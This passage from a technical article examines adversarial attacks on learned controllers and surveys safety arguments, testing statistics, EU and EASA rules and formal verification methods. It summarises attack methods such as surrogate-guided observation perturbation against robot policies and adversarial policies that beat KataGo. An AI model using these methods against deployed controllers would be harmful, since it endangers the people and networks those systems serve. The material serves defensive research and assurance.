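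In a simulation with six cells and 50 phones, one cell served an average of 4.27 phones when it sent accurate information and 10.61 when it sent false information. That is about 2.5 times as many, an increase of 148.5%. The paper's headline figure, "248.5% greater", mistakenly presents the ratio as the increase. The cell that lost the most phones dropped from 14.3 to 8.2. When two cells sent false information at once, that same cell lost half of its phones.

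Aizikovich and colleagues also built a detector that learns each cell's normal behaviour in the context of the other cells. It caught all the false reports in their test, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. But the attacker had optimised its reports only to fool the forecast. Judging by the history of image defences, an attacker that also tried to evade the detector might be much more successful.

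The protocol did not require the changes to be small. A cell that writes its own reports can send any values the controller accepts, so keeping the changes small matters only if somebody is checking for large ones.

### Robots trained to be safe

Safe reinforcement learning uses accurate observations to train a policy to earn reward while keeping a separate count of violations below a limit. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker changes every number in the observation by up to a fixed amount.

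Their attacker knows very little about its target. It has 20 recordings of safe behaviour and a simulator for the same task, but no access to the controller's weights and no chance to try inputs on it beforehand. It prepares three models:

- a score that separates the states in the safe recordings from the states that the attacker's own practice policy visits
- the practice policy itself, which stands in for the target
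- a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action

At each step, the attacker looks for a change to the observation that would make the stand-in controller choose an action whose predicted result is unlike the safe recordings. It then sends the altered observation to the real controller, relying on the two to react alike.

In DroneRun, a simulated drone has to stay inside a corridor and below a speed limit for up to 300 steps. It committed no violations without an attack and about 256 per run when the attack made its largest changes to the observations. In tests on five tasks, with three sizes of change each, the attack caused more violations than random noise in 12 of 15 cases. Attacks built from recordings of a different controller for the same task worked about as well as those built from recordings of the target, so keeping the deployed controller's logs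 secret would not help much.

Reward was a poor warning sign of an attack. In a driving task, the average number of speeding steps rose from 0.01 to 11.93 while reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so an operator who monitored reward alone would probably have missed the attack. The total number of violations per run can also mislead. In a drone task, larger changes to the observations ended most runs early, which lowered the number of violations per run even though violations per step kept rising.

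Fan and colleagues then attacked policies with built-in defences. Training on attacked observations helped somewhat in one task but increased violations in DroneRun, from 66 per run for the undefended policy to between 108 and 259 for the defended ones. A smoothness penalty like the one Zhang and colleagues introduced worked better. Its best version reduced violations from 97 to 0.8 in a driving task and from 66 to 0 in DroneRun, but reward in DroneRun without any attack fell from 1,137 to 553.

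The attack also worked on a real wheeled robot that drove around an indoor track using a camera. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, compared with none of 5 runs with random noise of the same size and none of 20 runs with no interference. The attacker altered the 130 numbers that the robot's software had computed from the camera image and the motion sensors, not the image itself, so it must already have broken into the perception system. An intruder with that much access would have no obvious reason to keep the changes small, so this experiment is better evidence of the controller's sensitivity than of a likely attack.

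### Legal moves in Go

In the board game Go, the attacker's admissible set is every sequence of legal moves. Both players see the whole board, so neither can falsify an observation, and the program rejects illegal moves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones. The attacker did not play Go well in general, but human experts could learn its method and beat KataGo with it unaided.

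Later attempts to fix the weakness had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions from the known attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the old attackers, but newly trained attackers won 78% to 91% of their games against the defended programs. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

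KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself and its average performance was excellent, yet a weak player could beat it repeatedly. Go is an easier case than a network link in one respect, because its rules are fixed and a simulator can reproduce them perfectly.

### When a search finds nothing

A successful attack refutes a safety claim, provided that an attacker could produce the trace. Noise is the main complication. Ahmed and colleagues found that the highest-scoring trace in a search usually scored lower when rerun, because picking the top score partly selects for luck. They now use the last tenth of each search to rerun the best candidates.

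An unsuccessful attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one, because the search may have missed an attack that works. The agent that Chen and colleagues trained against CUBIC lowered CUBIC's utilisation by 8 points, while a trace built against Vegas lowered it by 19. A tester who relied only on the attack trained against CUBIC would have reported less than half of the known damage.

The damage a search finds also depends on how the network is represented. Ahmed and colleagues ran the same genetic algorithm against BBR for the same length of time with two representations of the link. The worst trace made BBR lose 14% of the available throughput when the attacker chose the individual moments at which the link could deliver a packet, and 79% when it chose bandwidth and latency over longer intervals.

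Fan and colleagues' results contain two similar warnings. The policy that had 0.8 violations per run under their attack had 7.5 when the attacker could use the policy's own gradients. In another driving task, some unusually slow and cautious policies had no violations for changes of up to 0.10, even when the attacker could use their gradients. They had between 29 and 68 at 0.20, so the result of no violations applies only to attackers limited to changes of up to 0.10.

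If 300 independent random traces produce no failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of traces from the same generator cause one. This bound is of little use against an attacker, who may choose traces that the generator would almost never produce. Guided searches like AdvNet's usually find more failures than random testing, but they don't sample independently, so a search that finds none doesn't provide even this bound.

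A search that finds no attack is still useful for comparing controllers and catching mistakes early. If the same search breaks an earlier version of a controller but not the current one, the change probably helped. A tester can also plant a known flaw in a controller and check that the search finds it. If the search misses the planted flaw, its failure to find other flaws is little evidence that none exist.

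## Why does the burden of proof change?

An operator deciding whether to put a controller on a live network needs more than a failed search for attacks. Safety engineers write a safety argument, a structured case that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many rely on a long record of trouble-free running, which is good evidence about chance failures but very weak evidence about an attacker who writes the controller's observations.

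### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety argument has a top claim, such as "this buffer never overflows". The engineer divides it into narrower claims, explains why they together establish the top one, and supports each with evidence such as test results or a calculation. The engineer also relies on assumptions without supporting them in the argument.

The two controllers on the toy link show how much can depend on an assumption. The link carries 10 packets per step and its buffer holds 20 more. One controller sends 12 − d packets, where d is the reported delay, and the other sends either 6 or 9.

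| | Sends 12 − d | Sends 6 or 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The buffer never overflows | The buffer never overflows |
| Supporting claim | The queue settles at 2 packets | The controller never sends more than 9 packets |
| Evidence | A calculation, confirmed by test runs | The code has only two possible outputs |
| Assumptions | The link carries 10 packets per step, nobody else uses it, and every report is accurate | The link carries 10 packets per step and nobody else uses it |

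The first controller's argument depends on the reports being accurate. When an attacker writes the reports, that assumption is false and the argument's top claim no longer follows. The second controller's argument is unaffected because it does not depend on that assumption.

The assumption that receivers are honest is easy to miss because it often enters through the evidence and nobody writes it down. Every acknowledgement in Aurora's training simulator was true, so test results from that simulator support claims about Aurora's behavior only when receivers are honest, even if the claims don't mention receivers.

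Researchers have begun to adapt safety arguments to trained policies. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents a method, AMLAS-RL, and applies it to a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without running out of energy, hitting obstacles or spending too long in unsafe zones. All three requirements concern the vehicle's true state, as safety properties should.

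Evidence that one component works well may not show that the whole system is safe. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict what an action will do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that accurate prediction alone does not establish safety. In their hypothetical example, a robot's model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves the robot no time to stop. They also note that a model used to evaluate a controller provides better evidence if it is independent of the controller and covers the conditions of use. A simulator with no dishonest receivers can't show what a dishonest receiver would do, even if it is accurate in other respects.

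### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials, such as n complete connections, and each has the same probability p of ending in failure. The probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

as Butler and Finelli (1991) set out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If no trial fails, the tester can ask how large p could be without making that result surprising. The usual threshold for surprise is 5%, so the tester solves

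(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. With a higher p, at least 95% of such test runs would have contained a failure. This is where the figure of 1% for 300 clean traces came from, and a million clean trials give a bound of 3 in a million.

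The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the tester notices every failure, and that p is the same in use as in testing. The last assumption is reasonable only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use.

Even without an attacker, this method cannot establish the reliability that some systems need. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the commonly quoted requirement that a civil airliner have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They note that this rate still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

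Butler and Finelli calculate the expected wait for a single failure in a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. The wait is over a million years with one copy on test, 114,155 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. A precise estimate of the failure probability would require far more than one failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different method, in which an observer starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate and updates it as the software runs. After t_0 hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

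t_0 / (t_0 + t)

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. For an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the observer has to watch a billion hours first. Someone with a good reason to trust the software from the start can do better, but nearly all of their confidence then comes from that reason rather than from the testing. In one of their examples, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours has to more or less believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

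Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. Common faults show up first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the software less. In data from a command and control system, total testing time had reached 22 times the estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which only more testing would reveal. This is a particular concern for a learned controller, because retraining can change its response to every input, so clean trials from before the retraining may provide very little evidence about how it behaves afterward.

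Network controllers are much cheaper to test than aircraft. A large content provider serves billions of connections, and three billion without a failure would put the bound on the failure rate at one in a billion. For these systems, running enough trials is easier than making sure that conditions in use resemble those in testing.

Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability is always relative to a particular environment. They knew of no way to predict from results in one environment how the software would do in another, or even to measure how demanding an environment is. An attacker who starts to write a controller's observations puts the controller in a different environment.

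### A one-in-a-billion sequence

Suppose a controller has passed a million trials, and that one admissible sequence of observations makes it fail disastrously. In normal use the sequence turns up once in a billion connections. The probability that it appeared somewhere in the million trials is

1 − (1 − 10^-9)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

999 out of 1,000 such test campaigns would miss the failure-triggering sequence. The tester's bound of 3 in a million is correct, since the true failure rate in ordinary use is one in a billion. But an attacker who knows the sequence can send it on every connection, which raises the failure rate to 100% if the plant responds the same way each time.

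Test results can still limit the failure rate under some attacks. Suppose an attacker can make any sequence at most k times as likely as it was in testing. The failure rate under attack is then at most k times the failure rate in testing, or 3k in a million after a million clean trials. With k = 100, the bound is 0.03%, which an operator might accept. An attacker who can only make bad network conditions somewhat more common could have a k of this size. For an attacker who can send a one-in-a-billion sequence at will, k is one billion and the bound is far above 100%. If testing could never have produced the sequence, as with the false acknowledgements missing from Aurora's simulator, no finite k is large enough.

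Rare faults also seem to be plentiful. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Leaving such a fault unfixed is sensible if only chance can trigger it, but not if somebody is looking for it, since it may take only a moment to trigger on purpose.

The calculated reliability of a backup system depends on whether its parts fail independently. Engineers sometimes have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. Butler and Finelli consider a case where each version fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together about 3 times in 10^12 executions, or once in about 90 million hours at one execution per second. They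 consider the assumption of independence unjustified because experiments cannot confirm it at such low failure rates and the other arguments for it are too weak. They calculate that without independence, the probability of failure in any given hour could be as high as 1%. Littlewood and Strigini add that separate teams tend to make similar errors.

Even perfect independence would not be enough against an attacker. A joint failure probability as small as 3 in 10^12 still means that two versions fail together on some inputs, and an attacker needs only one such input.

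### Two things to prove

Against an attacker, the designer has to show that failure is impossible within stated limits, rather than rare. Let R be the set of observation sequences that the stated attacker can really produce, and let A be the set that the designer has written down as admissible. The designer then has to justify two claims:

1. Every sequence in R is also in A.
2. For every allowed starting state and every sequence in A, the plant stays out of the bad states B.

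A worst-case safety argument rests on two claims. The first is that the set A contains every manipulation the attacker can carry out. The second is that the controller avoids the bad state under every manipulation in A. If both claims are true, the attacker cannot cause the bad state. If A omits a manipulation the attacker can carry out, a proof of the second claim may not apply to the real system. If A also includes manipulations the attacker cannot carry out, a proof of the second claim still shows that the attacker cannot cause the bad state, but the claim is harder to prove and may be false even though the real system is safe.

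Evidence for the first claim comes from the protocol's specification, the code that accepts or rejects messages, and records of who can write to each channel. This evidence can go out of date. If a software update relaxes one check on incoming messages, R grows and the designer has to revisit the argument, even if the controller hasn't changed.

A network model used by congestion-control researchers shows how the first claim can fail. *"Solving" Congestion Control* describes a simplified version in which packets join a single queue and cross a link of fixed speed. An adversary may then delay each packet by up to D seconds, in any pattern that preserves their order. The model assigns no probabilities to these delays, so it is much easier to justify than a random model, because the researcher has to know only what a network can do, not how often it does it. The adversary represents ordinary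 complications, such as Wi-Fi routers that hold packets back and send them in batches. A controller that works for every choice of delays also works on any network that stays within the model's limits.

A dishonest receiver can violate the model's limits on delay. It can acknowledge a packet before the packet arrives, which makes the measured delay shorter than the model allows, or withhold an acknowledgement for longer than D. The model also excludes the trace that made BBR stall in the *AdvNet* experiments, because later packets overtook earlier ones in that trace. Assuming no reordering is reasonable for ordinary networks, where reordering is uncommon, but not if the threat model includes an attacker who controls a router.

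The second claim requires a proof, or a search that covers all of A. Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons to be careful with proofs. A proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings rather than to the product in the real world. They expected better techniques to reduce the first problem, and machine-checked proofs have done so. The second problem remains, as they predicted. For a controller under attack, the most worrying mismatch is between A and R.

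A single sequence in A that leads to a bad state refutes the second claim. A search that finds none leaves the claim unproved, unless the search was exhaustive, like the one over the 1,048 entries that a dishonest vehicle could make in the I-SIG traffic system. A million failed attacks may be encouraging, but no formula turns them into a limit on what the next attacker can do, whereas every clean trial in statistical testing lowers the bound a little.

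### Is a worst-case standard too strict?

One objection to a worst-case standard is that no useful controller could meet it. If the attacker can send any report at any time, no controller can guarantee better performance than one that ignores its reports. On a link of uncertain capacity, that controller would have to send at the lowest speed the link might support. Ordinary TCP would also fail the standard, because of the attacks that Savage and colleagues found, yet people kept using it across the internet.

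This is a good reason to define A carefully. If A contains reports that the receiving software would reject, the designer should remove them. If the software does accept the harmful reports, the proof failed because of a real weakness, which the designer can fix by adding a check, such as a skipped packet number, or by giving the controller a trusted channel. The designer can also settle for a weaker property. For example, the TCP redesign with nonces guaranteed only that a misbehaving receiver could not slow anyone else's transfer, which is probably all most operators would want.

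A second complaint is that real attackers have limited money and patience. Proving a controller safe against attackers with unlimited resources may waste effort on attacks that nobody would pay for. It may also address the wrong threat, because someone who can flood a link with traffic doesn't need to deceive the controller.

A designer can account for the difficulty of an attack by stating how the worst case grows with the attacker's budget. On the toy link, a report can show a delay of at most 12, however long the queue is. Suppose the attacker's budget lets it understate the delay by at most m. If m is no more than 10, the controller that sends 12 − d keeps the queue to at most m + 2 packets, whatever false reports the attacker chooses. If m is above 10, this guarantee fails because the attacker can push the queue past 12. Even an honest report would then show only 12, so the attacker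 can keep the reported delay below 2. The controller then sends more than 10 packets at every step, and the queue grows until the buffer overflows.

Blink, which diverts traffic when half of its 64 sampled flows seem to be resending packets, is a more realistic example. Meier and colleagues derived a formula for how many of the 64 places an attacker can expect to hold by the end of a sampling period. An attacker who generates 0.1% of the traffic can expect to hold about 4, one who generates 0.5% about 17, and one who generates just over 1.1% the 32 needed to trigger a diversion. An operator who knows how much traffic a botnet can generate can use these figures to decide whether Blink is safe enough for a particular destination, but would want a margin because they are expected values.

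The budget has to measure something the attacker actually needs, such as traffic, hijacked phones or stolen keys. A cap on m that nothing enforces has the same problem as the perturbation ball. A budget can also mislead when an attack is easy to copy. Finding the one-in-a-billion sequence might take months of work, but sending it to a thousand other copies of the same controller may take almost no effort.

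The third complaint is that people accept many harms when they are rare. A video that freezes on one connection in 10,000 is a nuisance, and even in aviation people accept a small chance of catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini add that some proposed uses, such as robotic surgery, would replace human work that is quite prone to failure, so a moderately dependable machine could reduce the total risk. Refusing every system that lacks a worst-case proof might leave a more dangerous one in place.

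That seems right for chance failures. But an attacker who can cause a harm at will also decides how often it happens, so an operator can't simply assume that a tolerable rate measured without an attacker still applies. Comparing a learned controller with existing systems is fair only if both face the same attacker. That comparison may even favour the learned controller. In the *CCLab* tests, Orca and Canopy lost less of the link under attack than the handwritten controllers did.

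A more practical answer is to make separate claims about severe and mild harms. For the toy controller that sends 6 or 9 packets, a designer could claim that the buffer never overflows for any sequence of reports. This claim concerns the severe harm and needs a worst-case argument. It also requires leaving a tenth of the link unused. The designer could add that the controller normally uses 90% of the link, and that an attacker can reduce this to 60% but no further. The 90% figure can come from ordinary testing, since it describes performance without an attack, and the operator can decide whether 60% is tolerable.

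The complaints show that a designer should choose carefully which properties need a worst-case proof and against which attackers, but they don't make a clean test record better evidence of how the controller would behave under attack.

### What standards and regulations require

Most of the main standards and laws on this subject require a designer to identify threats, choose defences in proportion to the risk, and document the reasons. None of them requires the designer to prove a safety property for every observation an attacker could send.

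IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, predates modern machine learning. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing when engineers validate software at the strictest of its four safety levels. It also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Safety engineers traditionally dealt with accidents and left attackers to security specialists. Security-informed safety combines the two because an attacker can invalidate the assumptions of a safety argument. An engineer goes through each assumption in an existing argument, such as the accuracy of reports on the toy link, and considers whether an attacker could make it false.

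Carmakers currently handle the two subjects in separate documents. ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard on cybersecurity for road vehicles, requires engineers to analyse threats and risks. They trace the paths an attack could take, then rate how feasible each one is and how much damage it would do. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge that the attack needs, which comes close to a graded budget. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument for the AI system. It mainly covers errors and shortcomings in the system's own behaviour, so a carmaker whose learned controller reads messages from other vehicles would need both documents.

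Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It treats faults and errors separately from attacks, for which it requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The attacks it names include inputs designed to make a model err. A receiver or phone that sends false reports does not clearly count as an unauthorised third party, because the protocol authorises it to send reports, though presumably only true ones. Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and look for ways to connect their legal terms with machine-learning research.

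Article 15 was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed it because the supporting standards were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

The same regulation narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether a system counts as high-risk. A system used only to optimise performance, with no bearing on safety, no longer qualifies, but one whose failure would endanger health and safety does. A learned congestion controller for ordinary web traffic would therefore probably fall outside the rules, while a learned traffic-signal controller could fall within them if its failure might endanger road users.

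A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the standard that will detail the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The committee released its draft, *prEN 18282*, for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. If the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it can presume that its system complies with the requirements the standard covers. The draft has sections on adversarial testing, what the tester should assume the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. It states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and that its measures don't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. A provider may substitute another technique for one that isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the technical documentation justifies the choice. A worst-case proof would be strong evidence under such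 a standard, but the draft's stated aim is proportionate mitigation.

Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft. The EU will instead add the corresponding requirements to its aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for this purpose in a Notice of Proposed Amendment in November 2025.

The agency's earlier guidance, the 2024 edition of EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, has one objective for stability, which covers disturbances such as sensor noise, and another for robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. It also expects the test data to cover and represent well the whole operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. These requirements are sensible for natural conditions, but testing across the domain doesn't account for an attacker, because a false report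 can fall within that domain, as the figures of an idle link do for Aurora. Where the paper expects formal methods, they are for checking that converting a trained model into its final software or hardware has not changed its properties.

In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third edition that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that work with little or no human intervention. The consultation closed on 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA advised them to ask for evidence in proportion to the safety risk and to how far people rely on the system. The questions it suggested include how an operator would detect cyber threats and misuse once the system is in service.

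*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* points out that the United States has so far favoured voluntary guidance over binding duties. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes NIST AI 100-2, last updated in 2025, which classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes the known defences and their limits. A designer can use it to describe an attacker in standard terms, but it does not show what that attacker could send to a particular controller, which depends on the protocol and the software that reads the messages.

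## Can a learned controller be proved safe for every permitted observation?

Proving a controller safe means showing that no sequence of observations in the admissible set takes the plant into a bad state. In the I-SIG traffic system, researchers could try all 1,048 entries, but a network that reads real numbers has far too many possible inputs to test each one. Formal verification instead covers whole ranges of inputs at once. With it, researchers can now prove a good deal about what small networks output, but much less about how the plant responds.

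### Verification queries

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. The solver checks whether any input x satisfies P while N(x) satisfies Q. The engineer writes Q as the negation of the property they want, so if such an input exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample. Otherwise, the property holds for every input that satisfies P.

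Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with 0, an operation called ReLU. Suppose the designer wants the output to be positive for every input. P then allows any input, and Q is "the output is 0 or less". The input (1, 1) gives:

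- first hidden layer: max(0, 1 + 2 + 1) = 4 and max(0, −5 + 1 + 2) = 0
- second hidden layer: max(0, −2 × 4 + 1) = 0 and max(0, 3 × 4 − 3) = 9
- output: 0 − 2 × 9 = −18

This one input refutes the property.

A solver can also prove that a property holds, because each ReLU has only two modes, passing its total on or outputting 0. Once the solver fixes the mode of every neuron, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. The toy network has 2^4 = 16 combinations of modes, while Aurora's 48 neurons have about 2.8 × 10^14. Solvers can rule out most combinations in large groups, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast for every network.

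This kind of proof became well known through ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers compressed its tables of advice into neural networks, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver designed for ReLU networks. Eliyahu and colleagues use its successor, Marabou. ACAS Xu is still a standard benchmark, although *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that many solvers perform similarly on it and differ much more on other learned policies.

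These benchmarks test one decision at a time. A proof that the network never advises a climb in a certain situation doesn't show that the two aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on how both move afterwards.

### Checking several steps

Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool, whiRL, that extends a query over k time steps. It joins k copies of the network, one for each step, into a larger network and adds a transition relation that specifies which inputs can follow which. In their example, the toy network's two inputs stay between −1 and 1. They rise by up to 0.5 after a positive output and fall by up to 0.5 otherwise. For three steps, the joined network has six inputs and three outputs, and the query is whether any of those outputs can reach 10.

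This technique is bounded model checking. Let h_1, ..., h_k be the inputs that the controller receives at successive steps. For Aurora, each h_i is a history of recent measurements. The solver looks for values that satisfy all of these conditions:

- Start(h_1), so the sequence begins in a permitted way
- Next(h_i, h_{i+1}) for every i from 1 to k − 1, so each input can follow the one before
- Bad(h_i) for at least one i

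The relation Next is hard to write exactly, because the next input depends on the environment as well as the controller. Where Eliyahu and colleagues can't be exact, they make it too permissive. Suppose a real queue can grow by at most 2 packets per step and the model allows 5. The model then includes every real sequence, so if the solver finds no route to a bad state, there is none in reality and the proof is sound. A counterexample may be spurious, meaning that it can't occur in reality, because it might depend on the queue growing by 4 packets in one step.

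For Aurora, Next requires little more than that the new history is the old one shifted by one interval, with a new entry at the end. This allows sudden jumps that no link in an honest network would produce. A dishonest receiver can produce many of these jumps by choosing its acknowledgements, so Next describes it much better than it describes an honest network. Some counterexamples that would be spurious on an honest network are therefore real attacks under a worst-case threat model.

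The other limitation is that a result for k steps does not cover step k + 1. On the toy link, the controller that sends 12 − d packets can add at most 2 packets per step to a buffer that holds 20. A ten-step check from an empty buffer finds no overflow for any sequence of reports. An eleven-step check finds one, because the attacker can report zero delay at every step.

### What whiRL found

Eliyahu and colleagues tested Aurora, the video controller Pensieve, and DeepRM, which decides when to start jobs on a computing cluster. In the table, a link is "excellent" if its reported latency stays within 1% of the minimum, with no loss.

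| Controller | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | On an excellent link, do not keep the same rate forever | No counterexample up to 10 steps |
| Aurora | On an excellent link, eventually raise the rate | Fails at 2 steps |
| Aurora | If at least half the packets go missing while latency stays low, cut the rate at once | Fails at 1 step |
| Aurora | If this loss continues, eventually cut the rate | No counterexample up to 8 steps; no answer for 9 or 10 |
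| Pensieve | If downloads are fast, do not stream the whole video at the lowest quality | Fails at every length from 2 to 8 steps |
| Pensieve | If downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty, do not keep choosing a higher quality | No counterexample from 2 to 8 steps |
| DeepRM | If the cluster is full, do not try to start a job (one test with small jobs, one with large) | Both fail at 1 step |
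| DeepRM | If there is room for a waiting job, start one (two tests) | One holds, one fails |

The paper is inconsistent about which DeepRM property holds. It names the property about small jobs on a half-used cluster but describes the one about a large job on an empty cluster.

Aurora's failure on an excellent link is serious and can occur without an attacker. In the counterexample, the controller repeatedly cuts its rate until it reaches the minimum, then stays there. The properties it satisfied already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the others never held. Longer training with the same reward would therefore probably not have helped.

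These results apply to variants of the three systems. Marabou couldn't handle Aurora's original neurons, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced them with ReLUs and retrained the network. Pensieve and DeepRM normally choose their actions partly at random, but the tested versions do not. Some of the original systems also have handwritten checks that override a bad decision.

For Aurora's last property, checks of up to three steps took seconds and checks of seven or eight took hours. The solver had not finished checking nine steps after 24 hours. Even an unlimited search of this kind could miss an attack, because it tests whether behavior can continue forever by looking for a loop in which the same inputs repeat. An attacker who keeps varying its reports might hold the rate up forever without creating a loop.

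### Interval propagation

Interval propagation is faster but less precise. It passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculates a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output.

Consider another controller for the toy link, where the reported delay d lies between 0 and 12. It has two hidden neurons:

- h_1 = max(0, d)
- h_2 = max(0, d − 5)

It sends 12 − h_1 + h_2 packets. This equals 12 − d for delays d up to 5 and 7 for longer delays, so the true range of its output is 7 to 12.

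Interval propagation gives a wider range. Over all permitted reports, h_1 lies between 0 and 12 and h_2 between 0 and 7, so the calculated output lies between 0 and 19. The method treats h_1 and h_2 as if they could vary independently, although both depend on d. It therefore can't prove that the controller never sends more than 14 packets, even though it never does.

The engineer can tighten the bound by splitting the input range. If the calculation is run separately for delays of 0 to 6 and 6 to 12, the calculated maximum output falls from 19 to 13, which proves the property. With four pieces, it falls to the true value of 12. But the computation required grows rapidly with the number of inputs. For a version of Aurora with ten intervals of history, cutting the range of each of its 30 inputs in half would give about a billion boxes to check.

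### Rewarding a controller for being provable

Canopy, which Yang and colleagues called C3 in an earlier version, uses interval propagation while training a modified Orca. Earlier verifiers only reported whether a property held, and Yang and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no answer can't guide a controller towards better behaviour. A controller that fails narrowly gets the same answer as one that fails badly.

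C3 therefore rewards partial success. The verifier calculates a range for the change in the congestion window and measures how much of that range complies with the property. If the range runs from −10 to 30 packets and the property forbids any decrease, three quarters of it complies, so the verifier's reward is 0.75. The total reward is

(1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × verifier's reward

with λ = 0.25 in the version that Yang and colleagues chose. The main property has two rules. The controller must not enlarge the window when recent queueing delays have all been in the top quarter of their range, and must not shrink it when they have all been in the bottom quarter.

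Yang and colleagues measured the result by dividing each range of delays into 50 slices and checking every slice at each time step of their test runs.

| | C3 | Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Slices certified, high-delay rule | 54–69% | 24–44% |
| Slices certified, low-delay rule | 67–75% | 14–43% |

All 50 slices passed at 50% to 66% of time steps for the high-delay rule and at 62% to 71% for the low-delay rule. A separate C3 model, trained to change its window by no more than 1% when the reported delay is wrong by up to 5%, had a complete certificate at 44% to 70% of steps, compared with fewer than 5% for Orca.

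Training for provability also improved ordinary performance in some respects. With large buffers, C3's 95th-percentile packet delay was 29% to 78% lower than Orca's, although C3 used 7.5% less of the link on the most variable connections. Canopy also lost less link utilization than Orca under the attacks in *CCLab*. The main drawback was slower training, at about a fifth of Orca's speed. Orca's score from the verifier fell during training, so the usual reward was making it harder to certify.

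This is a real improvement over Orca, but it is far from a proof for every permitted observation. An uncertified slice may be harmless, since intervals overestimate the range of possible outputs, but it may also be where an attacker would succeed. The percentages also cover only a small part of the input space, because only the queueing delay varies within its range, while throughput, loss and the other inputs keep the values that C3 recorded at that moment. A dishonest receiver can influence most of those inputs too.

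### From outputs to the plant

C3's certificates and most of whiRL's results concern how a controller responds to certain readings. Even with a perfect proof of this kind, the plant can be unsafe. The two-neuron controller above provably never sends more than 12 packets per step, but sending 12 at every step is enough to overflow the buffer.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a robot to drive around obstacles, then calculated guaranteed bounds on its speed and steering commands for errors of up to 0.01 in each input. For each recorded position, they picked nine pairs of commands from within those bounds and simulated each pair over the next control interval. The position passed if none caused a collision. They state that only the bounds on the commands are formally guaranteed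 and that the collision check does not prove closed-loop safety.

On the real robot, 99.2% of positions passed the one-step check, but 8% of runs ended in a collision. Even in those runs, 91% of positions passed. A robot can pass the check many times while driving towards a position where it will fail.

An output proof becomes a proof about the plant only when the engineer adds a model of the plant. For the controller that sends 6 or 9 packets, the model is one line of arithmetic: the link carries 10 packets per step, so the queue can't grow. Most plants need more work. The usual approach is to calculate the reachable set, which contains every state that the plant could be in at a given step. With an attacker, the set R_t grows into

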